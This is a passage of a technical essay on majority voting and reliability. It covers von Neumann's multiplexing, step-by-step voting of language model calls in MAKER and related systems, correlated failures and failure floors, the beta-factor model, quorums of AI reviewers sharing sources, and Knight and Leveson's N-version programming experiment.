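The recursion requires the three inputs of every organ to be independent, so each input needs its own copy of the circuit behind it. The number of copies triples with each level, reaching 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten levels and 3.5 billion for twenty. Von Neumann's *multiplexing* construction avoids this growth. It carries each signal on a bundle of N wires, which counts as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1. It also uses N copies of each organ, and each copy takes one wire from every incoming bundle. A restoring stage then splits every wire into three, shuffles the resulting 3N wires at random and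 feeds them in threes to N majority organs.

If a share η of the wires is wrong before the restoring stage, the share after it is close to the η′ of the recursion. A bundle goes wrong only if its share of wrong wires is far from the expected value, which becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. The size of the circuit grows in proportion to N, whatever its depth, but N has to be large. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, and supposed that the basic organs err 0.5% of the time. The computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He thought this was impractical with the components then available.

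Later work found the exact limits on ε. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no design with three-input organs can tolerate an ε of 1/6 or more, if each output feeds only one other organ. For five-input organs, Evans and Schulman put the limit at 7/30, or about 23%. Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed in 1977 that for a small enough ε, a circuit of s organs can be made reliable with a number of organs proportional to s log s. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis proved in 1991 that some functions need the factor log s, including the parity function, which determines whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

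The limit of 1/6 doesn't constrain systems in which an ordinary program counts the votes of language models, because the program's error rate ε is close to zero. But these systems usually pass a single result to the next step, whereas von Neumann kept whole bundles until the end. A single counting error therefore spoils the whole task, and a program that errs on average once in a million steps will spoil a million-step task 63% of the time.

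### Sampling until one answer leads by k

In November 2025 the AI lab of the IT services company Cognizant and its partners at UT Austin applied step-by-step voting to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate language model call for each move. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) refers to these calls as "microagents". Each one receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier reasoning, and returns the next move and the new position.

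At each step, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other, rather than fixing the number of votes in advance. Easy steps therefore end after k votes, and the system takes extra samples only where the answers disagree.

How often does this rule pick the right answer? Suppose there is one right and one wrong answer, and each sample is right with probability R = 1 − p, independently of the others. As in a single vote among nine workers, only the margin between the two answers matters. Exchanging right and wrong votes turns any race that the right answer wins into one that the wrong answer wins. The winner has k more votes than the loser, so the first race is (R/(1 − R))ᵏ times as probable as the second. One of the two answers wins eventually, so

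P(step is right) = Rᵏ/(Rᵏ + (1 − R)ᵏ).

Having several different wrong answers hardly changes the failure probability. A wrong answer with probability q can win only if it leads the right one by k at some point, which happens with probability (q/R)ᵏ. Adding this up over all the wrong answers gives at most ((1 − R)/R)ᵏ, practically the same as before.

The rule needs k/(2R − 1) samples on average, or very slightly fewer. For samples that are right 99% of the time, the results over 1,048,575 steps are:

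| Lead k | A step fails | Chance of any error | Samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 100% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 66% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1.1% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.01% | 5.1 |

A lead of three is too small for this task, and a lead of four is about enough. Each extra vote of lead makes a step 99 times less likely to fail, so the task can be 99 times as long at the same overall risk. A plain majority of nine would leave a 1.3% chance of error, close to the result for k = 4, but would take more than twice as many samples. Even if voting stopped once five samples agreed, it would need one more sample per step than the race.

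Giving each call several steps does not save work in the long run. A call that handles m steps returns an entirely correct answer with probability Rᵐ. If R is 99%, this is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The race would then take a very long time to produce k matching right answers, which is why MAKER's developers split the task as finely as they could.

### A million moves without an error

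The developers first measured error rates on random samples of steps for which they knew the right answers. Small models without special training in reasoning were about as accurate per move as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate hardly changed with the number of disks. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because they expected it to cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models in their comparison. They aimed for a 95% chance of finishing without error and calculated that k = 3 was enough. By the formula above, reaching that target with k = 3 requires the model to be wrong on less than 0.36% of steps. With at least three samples per step, the run took more than 3.1 million calls.

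MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have given a perfect result when applied to the same votes.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they can count as votes. If an answer is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), MAKER draws a new sample. About one in a thousand answers of normal length was wrong, compared with about one in ten very long ones. In one very long answer, the model wrongly treated moving disk 2 as legal, although disk 1 lay on top of it. This left three apparently legal moves, although the instructions specified only one, and the model repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

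Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them still mattered because errors tended to recur on the same steps. If all steps were equally hard and samples were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Without the filter, the developers counted many more. An earlier check had missed the problem. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times, but at one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to show a moderate overlap.

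Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. The positions are lists of disks from bottom to top, and on this step the model often read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The samples that made this error disagreed about where in the list disk 13 belonged. Because MAKER counts only identical answers as the same vote, the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which helped the right answer win. A single error rate for all steps cannot explain such a close vote, since it would practically never occur with independent errors at 1 in 1,000.

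Several features of the puzzle favoured this method:

- The prompt contained the strategy, so each call only had to apply a rule.
- Every step had exactly one right answer.
- The answers were short lists that a program could compare exactly.
- The model was usually right on every step, including the hardest.

Cognizant presents MAKER as a system for carrying out a known plan. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle, so the run is valuable for what it shows about error correction. In a smaller experiment, the developers had agents work out the plan too. The agents split multiplication problems into simpler parts and voted on how to split them. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

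### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

No other group appears to have repeated the million-step run, but Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the same voting rule on another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces on a line change places by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. That is only 168 moves for n = 12. OpenAI's o4-mini received the strategy and one move at a time, as in MAKER. It succeeded as follows:

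| Pieces per side | One sample per move | First to lead by 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Voting helped, but it still failed on a task several thousand times shorter than MAKER's. Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard steps on which the model was wrong more than half the time. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. When a model usually gets a step wrong, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. If the model is wrong 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten produces it only 1.7% of the time.

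An average error rate can hide such a step. If a model has a 60% error rate on one of 168 steps and makes no errors on the others, its average error rate is 0.36%. If every step had about that error rate, voting with a lead of three would carry the model through a million steps. For a long task, the designer therefore has to know the error rate on the worst steps. Testing a random sample of steps, as MAKER's developers did, can easily miss them.

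The LEAD method gives the model more context when its answers disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead instead of one, from both the current and previous positions, and all these predictions vote on the next move. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to revise it. However, LEAD looks ahead only after a disagreement, so it accepts an error that all the first samples share. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different steps, and they suggest combining models. They did not test MAKER's filter for confused answers.

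Step-by-step voting has also worked on arithmetic. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model computed an MD5 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls that each depended on earlier results. Three samples of a worker model voted on the result of each operation, with extra samples to break ties. The votes corrected occasional errors, most of them in reducing a large sum to 32 bits, and the system obtained the hash without an exact calculator. But the model that directed the work ran as a single copy, so voting could not correct its errors.

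*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER with error-correcting codes, in which many small local checks keep errors from spreading through a long message. It describes the similarity as only structural. Its mathematics covers agents that give either a sound answer or no answer, while MAKER's agents can be confidently wrong.

### Calculated and measured figures in the Six Sigma Agent

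The Six Sigma Agent, which Patel and colleagues presented in January 2026, takes the same approach to office work such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. A planner divides the work into small actions, and five agents carry out each one. If the largest group of matching answers has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

Its best-known result, 3.4 failures per million actions, appears among the experimental results next to the error rates of single models. According to an appendix, these figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", calculated for independent agents with a 5% error rate. Some of them are wrong. The formula gives 1.0 failures per million for 13 agents, which the paper overstates, and 33 for nine agents, where the paper gives 80.

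The calculation also assumes that 13 agents vote on every action, but the system usually stops after five. Under the 60% rule, three matching answers out of five are enough. With a 5% error rate, at least three of five agents are wrong on about 1,160 actions per million, and if their answers match, the system accepts the error without calling more agents. Even a rule that required four matching answers would let through up to 30 errors per million. The system can reach 3.4 errors per million only if wrong answers rarely match.

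Some of the other figures do seem to be measurements. Patel and colleagues report that 8% to 14% of actions needed extra votes, depending on the type of work, and that five parallel runs took 47% longer than a single one. They put the correlation between the errors of different model families at about 0.08, where 1 would mean that the agents always fail together. Their formula for correlated errors assumes that all agents are right or wrong together on a share ρ of actions, so the failure probability is about ρp, where p is a single agent's error rate. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, that is 4,000 failures per million. They nevertheless conclude, because of an algebra mistake, that the system can tolerate correlations of up to 0.99. The correct solution of their formula allows a correlation of only about 0.00005 if 13 agents are to stay below 3.4 failures per million.

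Patel and colleagues do not say how many actions they tested. Confirming a failure rate of 3.4 per million at 95% confidence would take about 880,000 checked actions in a row without a failure. MAKER's run was long enough, with 1,048,575 correct moves. If errors at different steps are independent, this puts its failure rate below 2.9 per million steps with 95% confidence, for one model on one puzzle.

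## How shared causes of failure limit what voting can gain

On the hardest steps of Checkers Jumping, the model was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes could not help even though it drew every sample separately. Separate sampling makes errors independent *on a fixed input*, so one wrong answer to a given question does not change the probability that the next is wrong. But the exponential bound for an average error rate p holds only if errors are independent *across inputs*, when the question is picked at random from those that users submit. If questions differ in difficulty, a wrong answer is evidence that the question is hard, which makes further wrong answers more likely. Patel and colleagues' assumption that different random seeds make errors independent therefore holds for a fixed input but fails across inputs of varying difficulty.

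On a fixed input, voting only finds the model's most probable answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whichever answer is more probable, even if that answer is wrong.

### Hard and easy inputs

Suppose that each component is wrong on 10% of inputs overall, like the spam classifiers, but that 5% of inputs are hard, and each component is wrong on 90% of those. Suppose also that the components fail independently on any given input. The hard inputs account for 4.5 of the 10 percentage points of error, and the other 5.5 come from the easy inputs, where each component is wrong 5.8% of the time.

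A majority of three is wrong on 97.2% of the hard inputs and 0.97% of the easy ones, which gives

0.05 × 97.2% + 0.95 × 0.97% = 5.8%.

With independence across inputs, it would be 2.8%. The next table shows where the errors come from as components are added. All figures are shares of all inputs.

| Components | Wrong on hard inputs | Wrong on easy inputs | Total | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
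| 1 | 4.50% | 5.50% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 4.86% | 0.92% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 4.96% | 0.17% | 5.1% | 0.86% |
| 9 | 5.00% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.09% |

Voting removes nearly all the errors on easy inputs. On hard inputs it slightly increases errors, because the wrong majority outvotes the few components that are right. The total error rate stays at about 5% however many components vote.

### Why separately written programs fail together

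Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed this effect for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. A program's failures on a fixed input are not random, because a program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Eckhardt and Lee therefore treated the writing of the program as the random event. They considered all the programs teams might write from one specification and defined θ(x) as the share that fail on input x.

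If two teams work separately, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Let E stand for the average over the inputs that users submit. One program then fails with probability p = E[θ], and

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Independence would give p² alone. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically all inputs. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts. This happens even if the teams share no code, never talk to each other and make different mistakes. In the example with hard and easy inputs, two components fail together on 4.4% of inputs instead of 1%, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong 44% of the time.

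Eckhardt and Lee give a simpler case with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns the average over all the teams that might have written the programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin landing heads twice.

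The size of the effect depends on how θ varies, and in 1985 there were hardly any data on that. Eckhardt and Lee chose a distribution that they considered reasonable, in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs lowers this rate roughly a hundredfold, but would lower it more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Voting can still reach any target failure rate under this distribution, because no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail.

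### Programs written by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, because an input that is awkward for one may be easy for another. For methods A and B,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

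Suppose that each of three methods has its own hard 5% of inputs, with the error rates above, and that these sets do not overlap. Two programs written by different methods then both fail on 0.82% of inputs, compared with 1% under independence. A majority vote of three programs, one from each method, is wrong on 2.3% of inputs, compared with 2.8% under independence and 5.8% for three programs written by the same method. With equal numbers of programs from each method, the ensemble's error approaches zero as it grows, because only about a third of the programs are wrong on any hard input.

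Few designers know in advance which inputs each method will find hard. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide methods among programs for certain systems that need only one working program. For systems that need two of three programs to work, they found no simple rule that holds without conditions nobody can verify in practice.

They also found an exact symmetry between the choice of input and the choice of program. Because inputs differ in difficulty, two random programs tend to fail on the same input. Because programs differ in quality, a program that has failed on one random input is more likely than average to fail on the next.

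### The failure floor

The 5% limit in the first example is a *failure floor*, the system failure probability that remains however many components vote. The difficulty function gives its general form. On an input with difficulty θ, the components fail independently with probability θ, so the majority's error is the binomial tail with θ in place of p. As n grows, this tends to 0 if θ is below one half, to 1 if θ is above it, and to ½ if θ is exactly one half. Averaging over inputs gives

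floor = P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½).

The floor is therefore the probability of drawing an input on which each component is wrong more than half the time. Inputs on which each component is wrong exactly half the time count at half weight. The average error rate does not determine the floor. If components are wrong 45% of the time on every input, the floor is zero. Components that are wrong only 1% of the time overall have a floor of 1% if all their errors fall on the same 1% of inputs.

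The formula holds for *exchangeable* components, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probabilities. *Odds Law* derives this from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If an exchangeable group could grow without limit, its components behave as if some shared circumstance were first set at random and each component then failed independently with the same probability. The circumstance can be the input, a misleading prompt or a faulty document that all the components read. The theorem does not cover some small groups, such as three classifiers whose errors always occur in pairs. These classifiers are exchangeable, but the pattern cannot continue in a larger group.

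In a plurality vote with many possible answers, the right answer can win without more than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as more samples are drawn from one model, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

If some inputs have a difficulty above one half, the best number of components can be finite. For example, suppose each component has a 60% chance of being wrong on the hardest 5% of inputs and a 10% chance on the rest. The majority's error falls from 12.5% for one component to 5.9% for three and 3.75% for nine. Beyond nine, it rises towards 5% because the added errors on hard inputs outweigh those avoided on easy ones. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which seven programs are best. In another of their examples, every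 program is right on all inputs outside a small set, and 60% of programs fail on each input in that set. A single program is then better than any vote.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, prove that a condition called *competence* rules out such harm. This condition requires that, for every t up to one half, inputs on which between t and half of the classifiers err are at least as common as inputs on which between half and 1 − t of them err. It held in all their tests on ensembles of neural networks and decision trees. They believed their result was the first of its kind, but Eckhardt and Lee had proved a similar theorem in 1985. Competence is sufficient but not necessary. The example with a 90% error rate on hard inputs violates it, yet voting still halves the error.

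Whether a floor exists at all can depend on an assumption about very rare inputs. Many papers on AI ensembles use a Gaussian model, in which each component has a hidden score made up of a shared part and a part of its own, both normally distributed, and errs if the score is too low. If ρ is the correlation between the scores, the floor according to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) is

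Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. For p = 10%, this gives 3.5% at ρ = 0.5 and about 25 in a million at ρ = 0.1. It is positive for every ρ above zero, because the shared part is occasionally bad enough to defeat most components. Eckhardt and Lee's first distribution has no floor because its difficulty stops at 10%. Ordinary tests can hardly tell the two assumptions apart, since the inputs that distinguish them are so rare.

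When correlations are larger, much of a single agent's error remains however many agents vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between different models. For agents that are right 80% of the time, it calculates from these that 21% to 90% of a single agent's error would remain with an unlimited number of voters.

### The beta-factor model

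Engineers met the same problem in hardware, where one maintenance error or one flood can disable all the pumps in a reactor's cooling system. Nuclear safety analysts introduced the *beta-factor model* in the 1970s to account for such common-cause failures, and the process industries later adopted it. The model divides a component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β of its failures has a shared cause that defeats all the components at once, and the remaining failures are independent. The system then fails with probability

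βp + (1 − βp) × P(majority fails through independent failures).

If three modules each fail independently on 1 demand in 1,000, two-out-of-three voting fails on 3 demands per million. If 5% of each module's failures instead come from a cause that all three share (β = 5%), that cause alone adds 50 failures per million, for a total of 53. Adding more modules would remove only the 3 per million that come from independent failures.

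The system's failure probability cannot fall below βp, so redundancy can reduce it by at most a factor of 1/β compared with a single component. A β of 5% limits the gain to 20-fold, and a β of 1% to 100-fold. Once independent failures are rarer than shared ones, a designer gains more from reducing β, for example by powering the modules from separate supplies, than from adding modules.

Safety standards account for shared causes of failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives an expected β of about 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics of diverse design, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). In the car industry, two components of a lower safety level can together meet the highest level, but only if they are properly independent of each other, as Lohn (2020) describes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*.

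*Who Audits Whom* applies the beta-factor model to AI systems that check each other's work. It starts from an earlier result that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge errs 10% of the time, this corresponds to a β of about 46%, roughly ten times the upper end of the range in the standard. Adding judges could then cut the error rate by little more than half. The conversion is exact only if a shared cause always makes every judge err, as the model assumes.

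Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the model to components of unequal reliability, such as their three readers of chemical hazard pages. A shared failure makes even the strongest component fail, so shared failures cannot be more frequent than that component's failures. They therefore define the probability of a shared failure as a fraction of the strongest component's failure probability. If that fraction is 100%, the vote can never do better than the strongest component alone.

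The beta-factor model's weakness is that it assumes a shared cause makes either every component fail or none, whereas a hard question may mislead nine models in ten. When fitted to the error rate and correlation in the example with hard and easy inputs, it predicts a floor of 4.0%, but the true floor is 5%. The model is still much easier to apply than a difficulty function, because it has only one parameter and nobody can fully observe a difficulty function.

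### What a correlation leaves open

Researchers often summarise dependence by the average correlation ρ between the errors of two components. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Among n components with the same error rate, the share of wrong votes varies from input to input with variance

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 this shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a positive ρ it approaches ρp(1 − p), as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, so the votes never settle around the average. Comparing the formula with the one for independent votes gives an *effective number of votes*,

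n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count for about ten. At 0.5, no number of voters counts for more than two.

The formula comes from Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to the panel of nine judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The formula describes an average of errors that have been scaled to equal variance, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that it gives the variance of the raw error rate directly only if all judges have equal error variances.

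A more serious limitation is that neither the correlation nor the effective number of votes determines how often the majority is wrong. For three components A, B and C,

P(majority wrong) = P(A and B wrong) + P(A and C wrong) + P(B and C wrong) − 2 P(all wrong).

The sum over pairs counts an input three times if all three components fail on it, so the last term subtracts two of those counts. Error rates and pairwise correlations determine the three pair terms but not the last term. With more components, they leave more terms undetermined.

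The components in each row of the next table have an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.37, so an unlimited number of them gives 2.7 effective votes.

| How often each component is wrong | Majority of three wrong | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 44% on 23% of inputs, never on the rest | 9.3% | 0% |
| 100% on 4.0% of inputs, 6.3% on the rest | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 90% on 5% of inputs, 5.8% on the rest | 5.8% | 5.0% |
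| Just over 50% on 17.4% of inputs, 1.6% on the rest | 8.8% | 17.4% |

The first of the four patterns is the worst for three components but the best for a very large ensemble. A designer who knew only the correlation could not tell whether adding components would eventually remove every error or nearly double the error rate.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture such dependence, and recent measurements support them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 questions, and every model got the same 17 questions (5.2%) wrong. Statistical models fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% to 2.6% of questions. The 5.2% figure is considerably uncertain because it rests on 17 questions, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the predictions.

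A correlation does set an upper limit on the floor. If components fail independently on each input with a common difficulty θ, then θ has mean p and variance σ² = ρp(1 − p). Write d = ½ − p for the distance from the mean to one half, and assume that d is positive. For any c > 0, θ can reach one half only if (θ − p + c)² reaches (d + c)². Markov's inequality then gives

P(θ ≥ ½) ≤ (σ² + c²)/(d + c)².

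The right-hand side is smallest at c = σ²/d, which leads to

floor ≤ ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* states this bound and shows that some patterns, including the one in the last row of the table, come arbitrarily close to it as long as ρ is not too large. For components with a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, the limit is 3.1%, while a pure shared shock with the same figures would give a floor of 0.7%.

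The bound can settle whether to add more votes or let one agent reason for longer. If the agent would still be wrong more than 3.1% of the time after unlimited reasoning, a large enough vote is better whatever form the dependence takes. If its error rate would fall to 2%, the two measured figures are not enough to tell which option is better. Both figures are estimates, so the bound is only as reliable as they are.

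### The worst case

If nothing is known about how the components' errors depend on one another, and the components need not be exchangeable, the majority of the three spam classifiers can be wrong on as many as 15% of messages. This happens when exactly two classifiers are wrong on every message where any of them is wrong. The rate cannot be higher because the three cast 300 wrong votes on 1,000 messages and a wrong majority requires at least two, so the majority can be wrong on at most 150 messages.

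In general, n components with average error rate p produce np wrong votes per input on average. If a wrong decision takes at least m wrong votes, then

P(wrong decision) ≤ np/m.

For majority voting, this limit approaches 2p in large ensembles. Theisen and colleagues confirm that the majority in some ensembles is wrong twice as often as the average member, but describe these ensembles as pathological cases that rarely arise in practice.

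A higher quorum for approval lowers the worst-case rate at which the group approves bad actions. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of bad actions. Under the worst possible dependence between their errors, the group approves 16.7% of bad actions with a three-vote quorum, 12.5% with a four-vote quorum and 10% with a unanimity rule. Without any assumption about dependence, only unanimity guarantees that the group approves no more bad actions than its average member.

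The same count gives the best case. A majority of three tolerates one wrong vote on every input, so it can always be right if the three error rates add up to no more than 100%. For example, three classifiers could each be wrong a third of the time without their majority vote ever being wrong. If only the individual error rates are known, the error rate of a majority vote could be anywhere from zero to nearly double their average.

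Even a correlation of exactly zero between every pair of components does not restore the exponential bound. The variance of the share of wrong votes is then p(1 − p)/n, and the inequality used for the floor gives

P(majority wrong) ≤ p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + n(½ − p)²).

If errors are only known to be pairwise independent, the upper bound on the majority's error rate falls only in proportion to 1/n. For nine components with p = 10%, this bound is 5.9%, compared with an error rate of 0.09% under full independence. The second step in deriving the exponential bound uses a product over all n components, which relies on large groups of errors being as rare as independence implies. Testing pairs of components cannot confirm that.

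### Counting root causes instead of reviewers

When the shared cause is a known part of the system, such as a database, a designer can trace it instead of estimating a correlation. For quorums of AI reviewers, He and Yu propose to do this with the *structural epistemic cut*, which is the smallest number of root causes that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. It resembles the f in f-fault tolerance, but it counts faulty causes instead of faulty components.

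Suppose at least three of five reviewers must approve the deletion of a database copy, and all five rely on the same monitoring service. If the service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, all five may approve. The cut is 1 because a single fault can cause the wrong decision, and the five votes provide no more evidence than one. Requiring unanimity leaves the cut at 1, since the same fault reaches every reviewer.

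If the service reaches only three of the reviewers and the other two each have their own source, the cut is still 1 with a quorum of three. With a quorum of four, it is 2, because one of the separate sources or reviewers must also fail. In general, if no cause reaches more than r reviewers and the quorum is m, the cut is at least m/r.

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers while keeping the quorum at three cannot raise the cut, because the three reviewers who could approve the action because of one fault can still do so. To raise the cut, the designer has to raise the quorum or give some reviewers separate sources. Discovering a hidden connection between sources can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged. He and Yu therefore recommend treating sources as shared when their origin is unknown, and they describe a controller that blocks an approved action if its cut is too low.

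They tested these ideas only in a simulation. It fed a faulty source to quorums in which two of three reviewers had to approve, and recorded how often they let through an unsafe action:

| Reviewers | Sources | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | One shared | 97.3% |
| Different models | One shared | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% |

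These figures are not evidence that separate sources matter more than different models, because the simulated reviewers were random draws with preset failure probabilities and the "different models" differed in little but their labels. He and Yu also excluded flaws in the model itself from the causes of failure in this comparison. If they had included them, three copies of one model would have had a cut of 1 even with separate sources. The simulation does illustrate that disagreement can be a useful warning sign. The reviewers disagreed in about 26% of cases with a shared source and about 91% with separate sources, because those with sound sources contradicted the one with the faulty source.

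He and Yu have also written 120 tasks for a test with real language models but have not reported results. In one task, a monitoring service reports no active queries on a database copy, while network records and the database's own status report show that clients are still connected. The test would measure how often real reviewers accept a false report and whether those with correct evidence reject the deletion.

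A system with a high cut can still be likely to fail, because the cut is the number of things that must go wrong, not a measure of how likely each of them is. Two reviewers with separate sources may also misjudge the same difficult case. If three otherwise perfect reviewers share a source that is wrong 2% of the time, their majority is wrong 2% of the time. If they instead use three independent sources of the same quality, their majority is wrong 0.12% of the time. That gain depends on the sources failing independently, which cannot be established from an incomplete record of where their data come from.

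## Do separately written programs fail independently?

The idea behind N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on each input, predates electronic computers. In an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, quoted by Avizienis (1990) in *Software Fault Tolerance*, Dionysius Lardner recommends giving the same calculation to separate human computers, preferably using different methods.

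Avizienis began to develop the method at UCLA in 1975. He and Liming Chen conjectured that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more programs. This is a weaker assumption than the statistical independence behind the exponential bound. It doesn't specify how rare identical faults will be, so a designer can't use it to calculate how reliable a vote is, and an experiment can hardly refute it. Some engineers assumed statistical independence in their calculations instead.

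N-version programming, as Avizienis defends it, is a strict procedure. The specification states what the programs must do but not how. The programming teams may not communicate with each other, because even a casual conversation could carry a mistake from one team to another. A coordinating team answers their questions only in writing. The specification can also require the teams to use different algorithms, programming languages and testing tools.

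By the mid-1980s, safety-critical systems relied on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system was protected if both programs made the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

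*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the launch interceptor specification that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding agents. The program reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor after checking 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

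The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the right outputs, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests, because a shared set would have filtered out common faults. All students had to use the same supplied function for comparing real numbers, so that rounding differences would not look like failures.

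Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. On average, a program failed on 702 inputs, or 0.07%.

| Programs wrong on the same input | Inputs |
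|---|---|
| 1 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate how many such inputs to expect if the failures were unrelated. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number as about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance cannot explain it.

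The dependence is clear in some pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have shared no failures.

The programs contained 45 faults in all. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault occurred at both universities. Faults that belonged to a single program were often slips. One programmer wrote y[i] where y[j] belonged, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests. The shared faults were subtler:

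- Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic. Near 0° and 180°, however, the cosine hardly changes, so a comparison of limited precision can treat different angles as equal.
- More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also means a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were among the 231.

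The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input in only eight cases. Programs can therefore share a fault without sharing many failures, because the rest of each program affects when the fault causes a failure.

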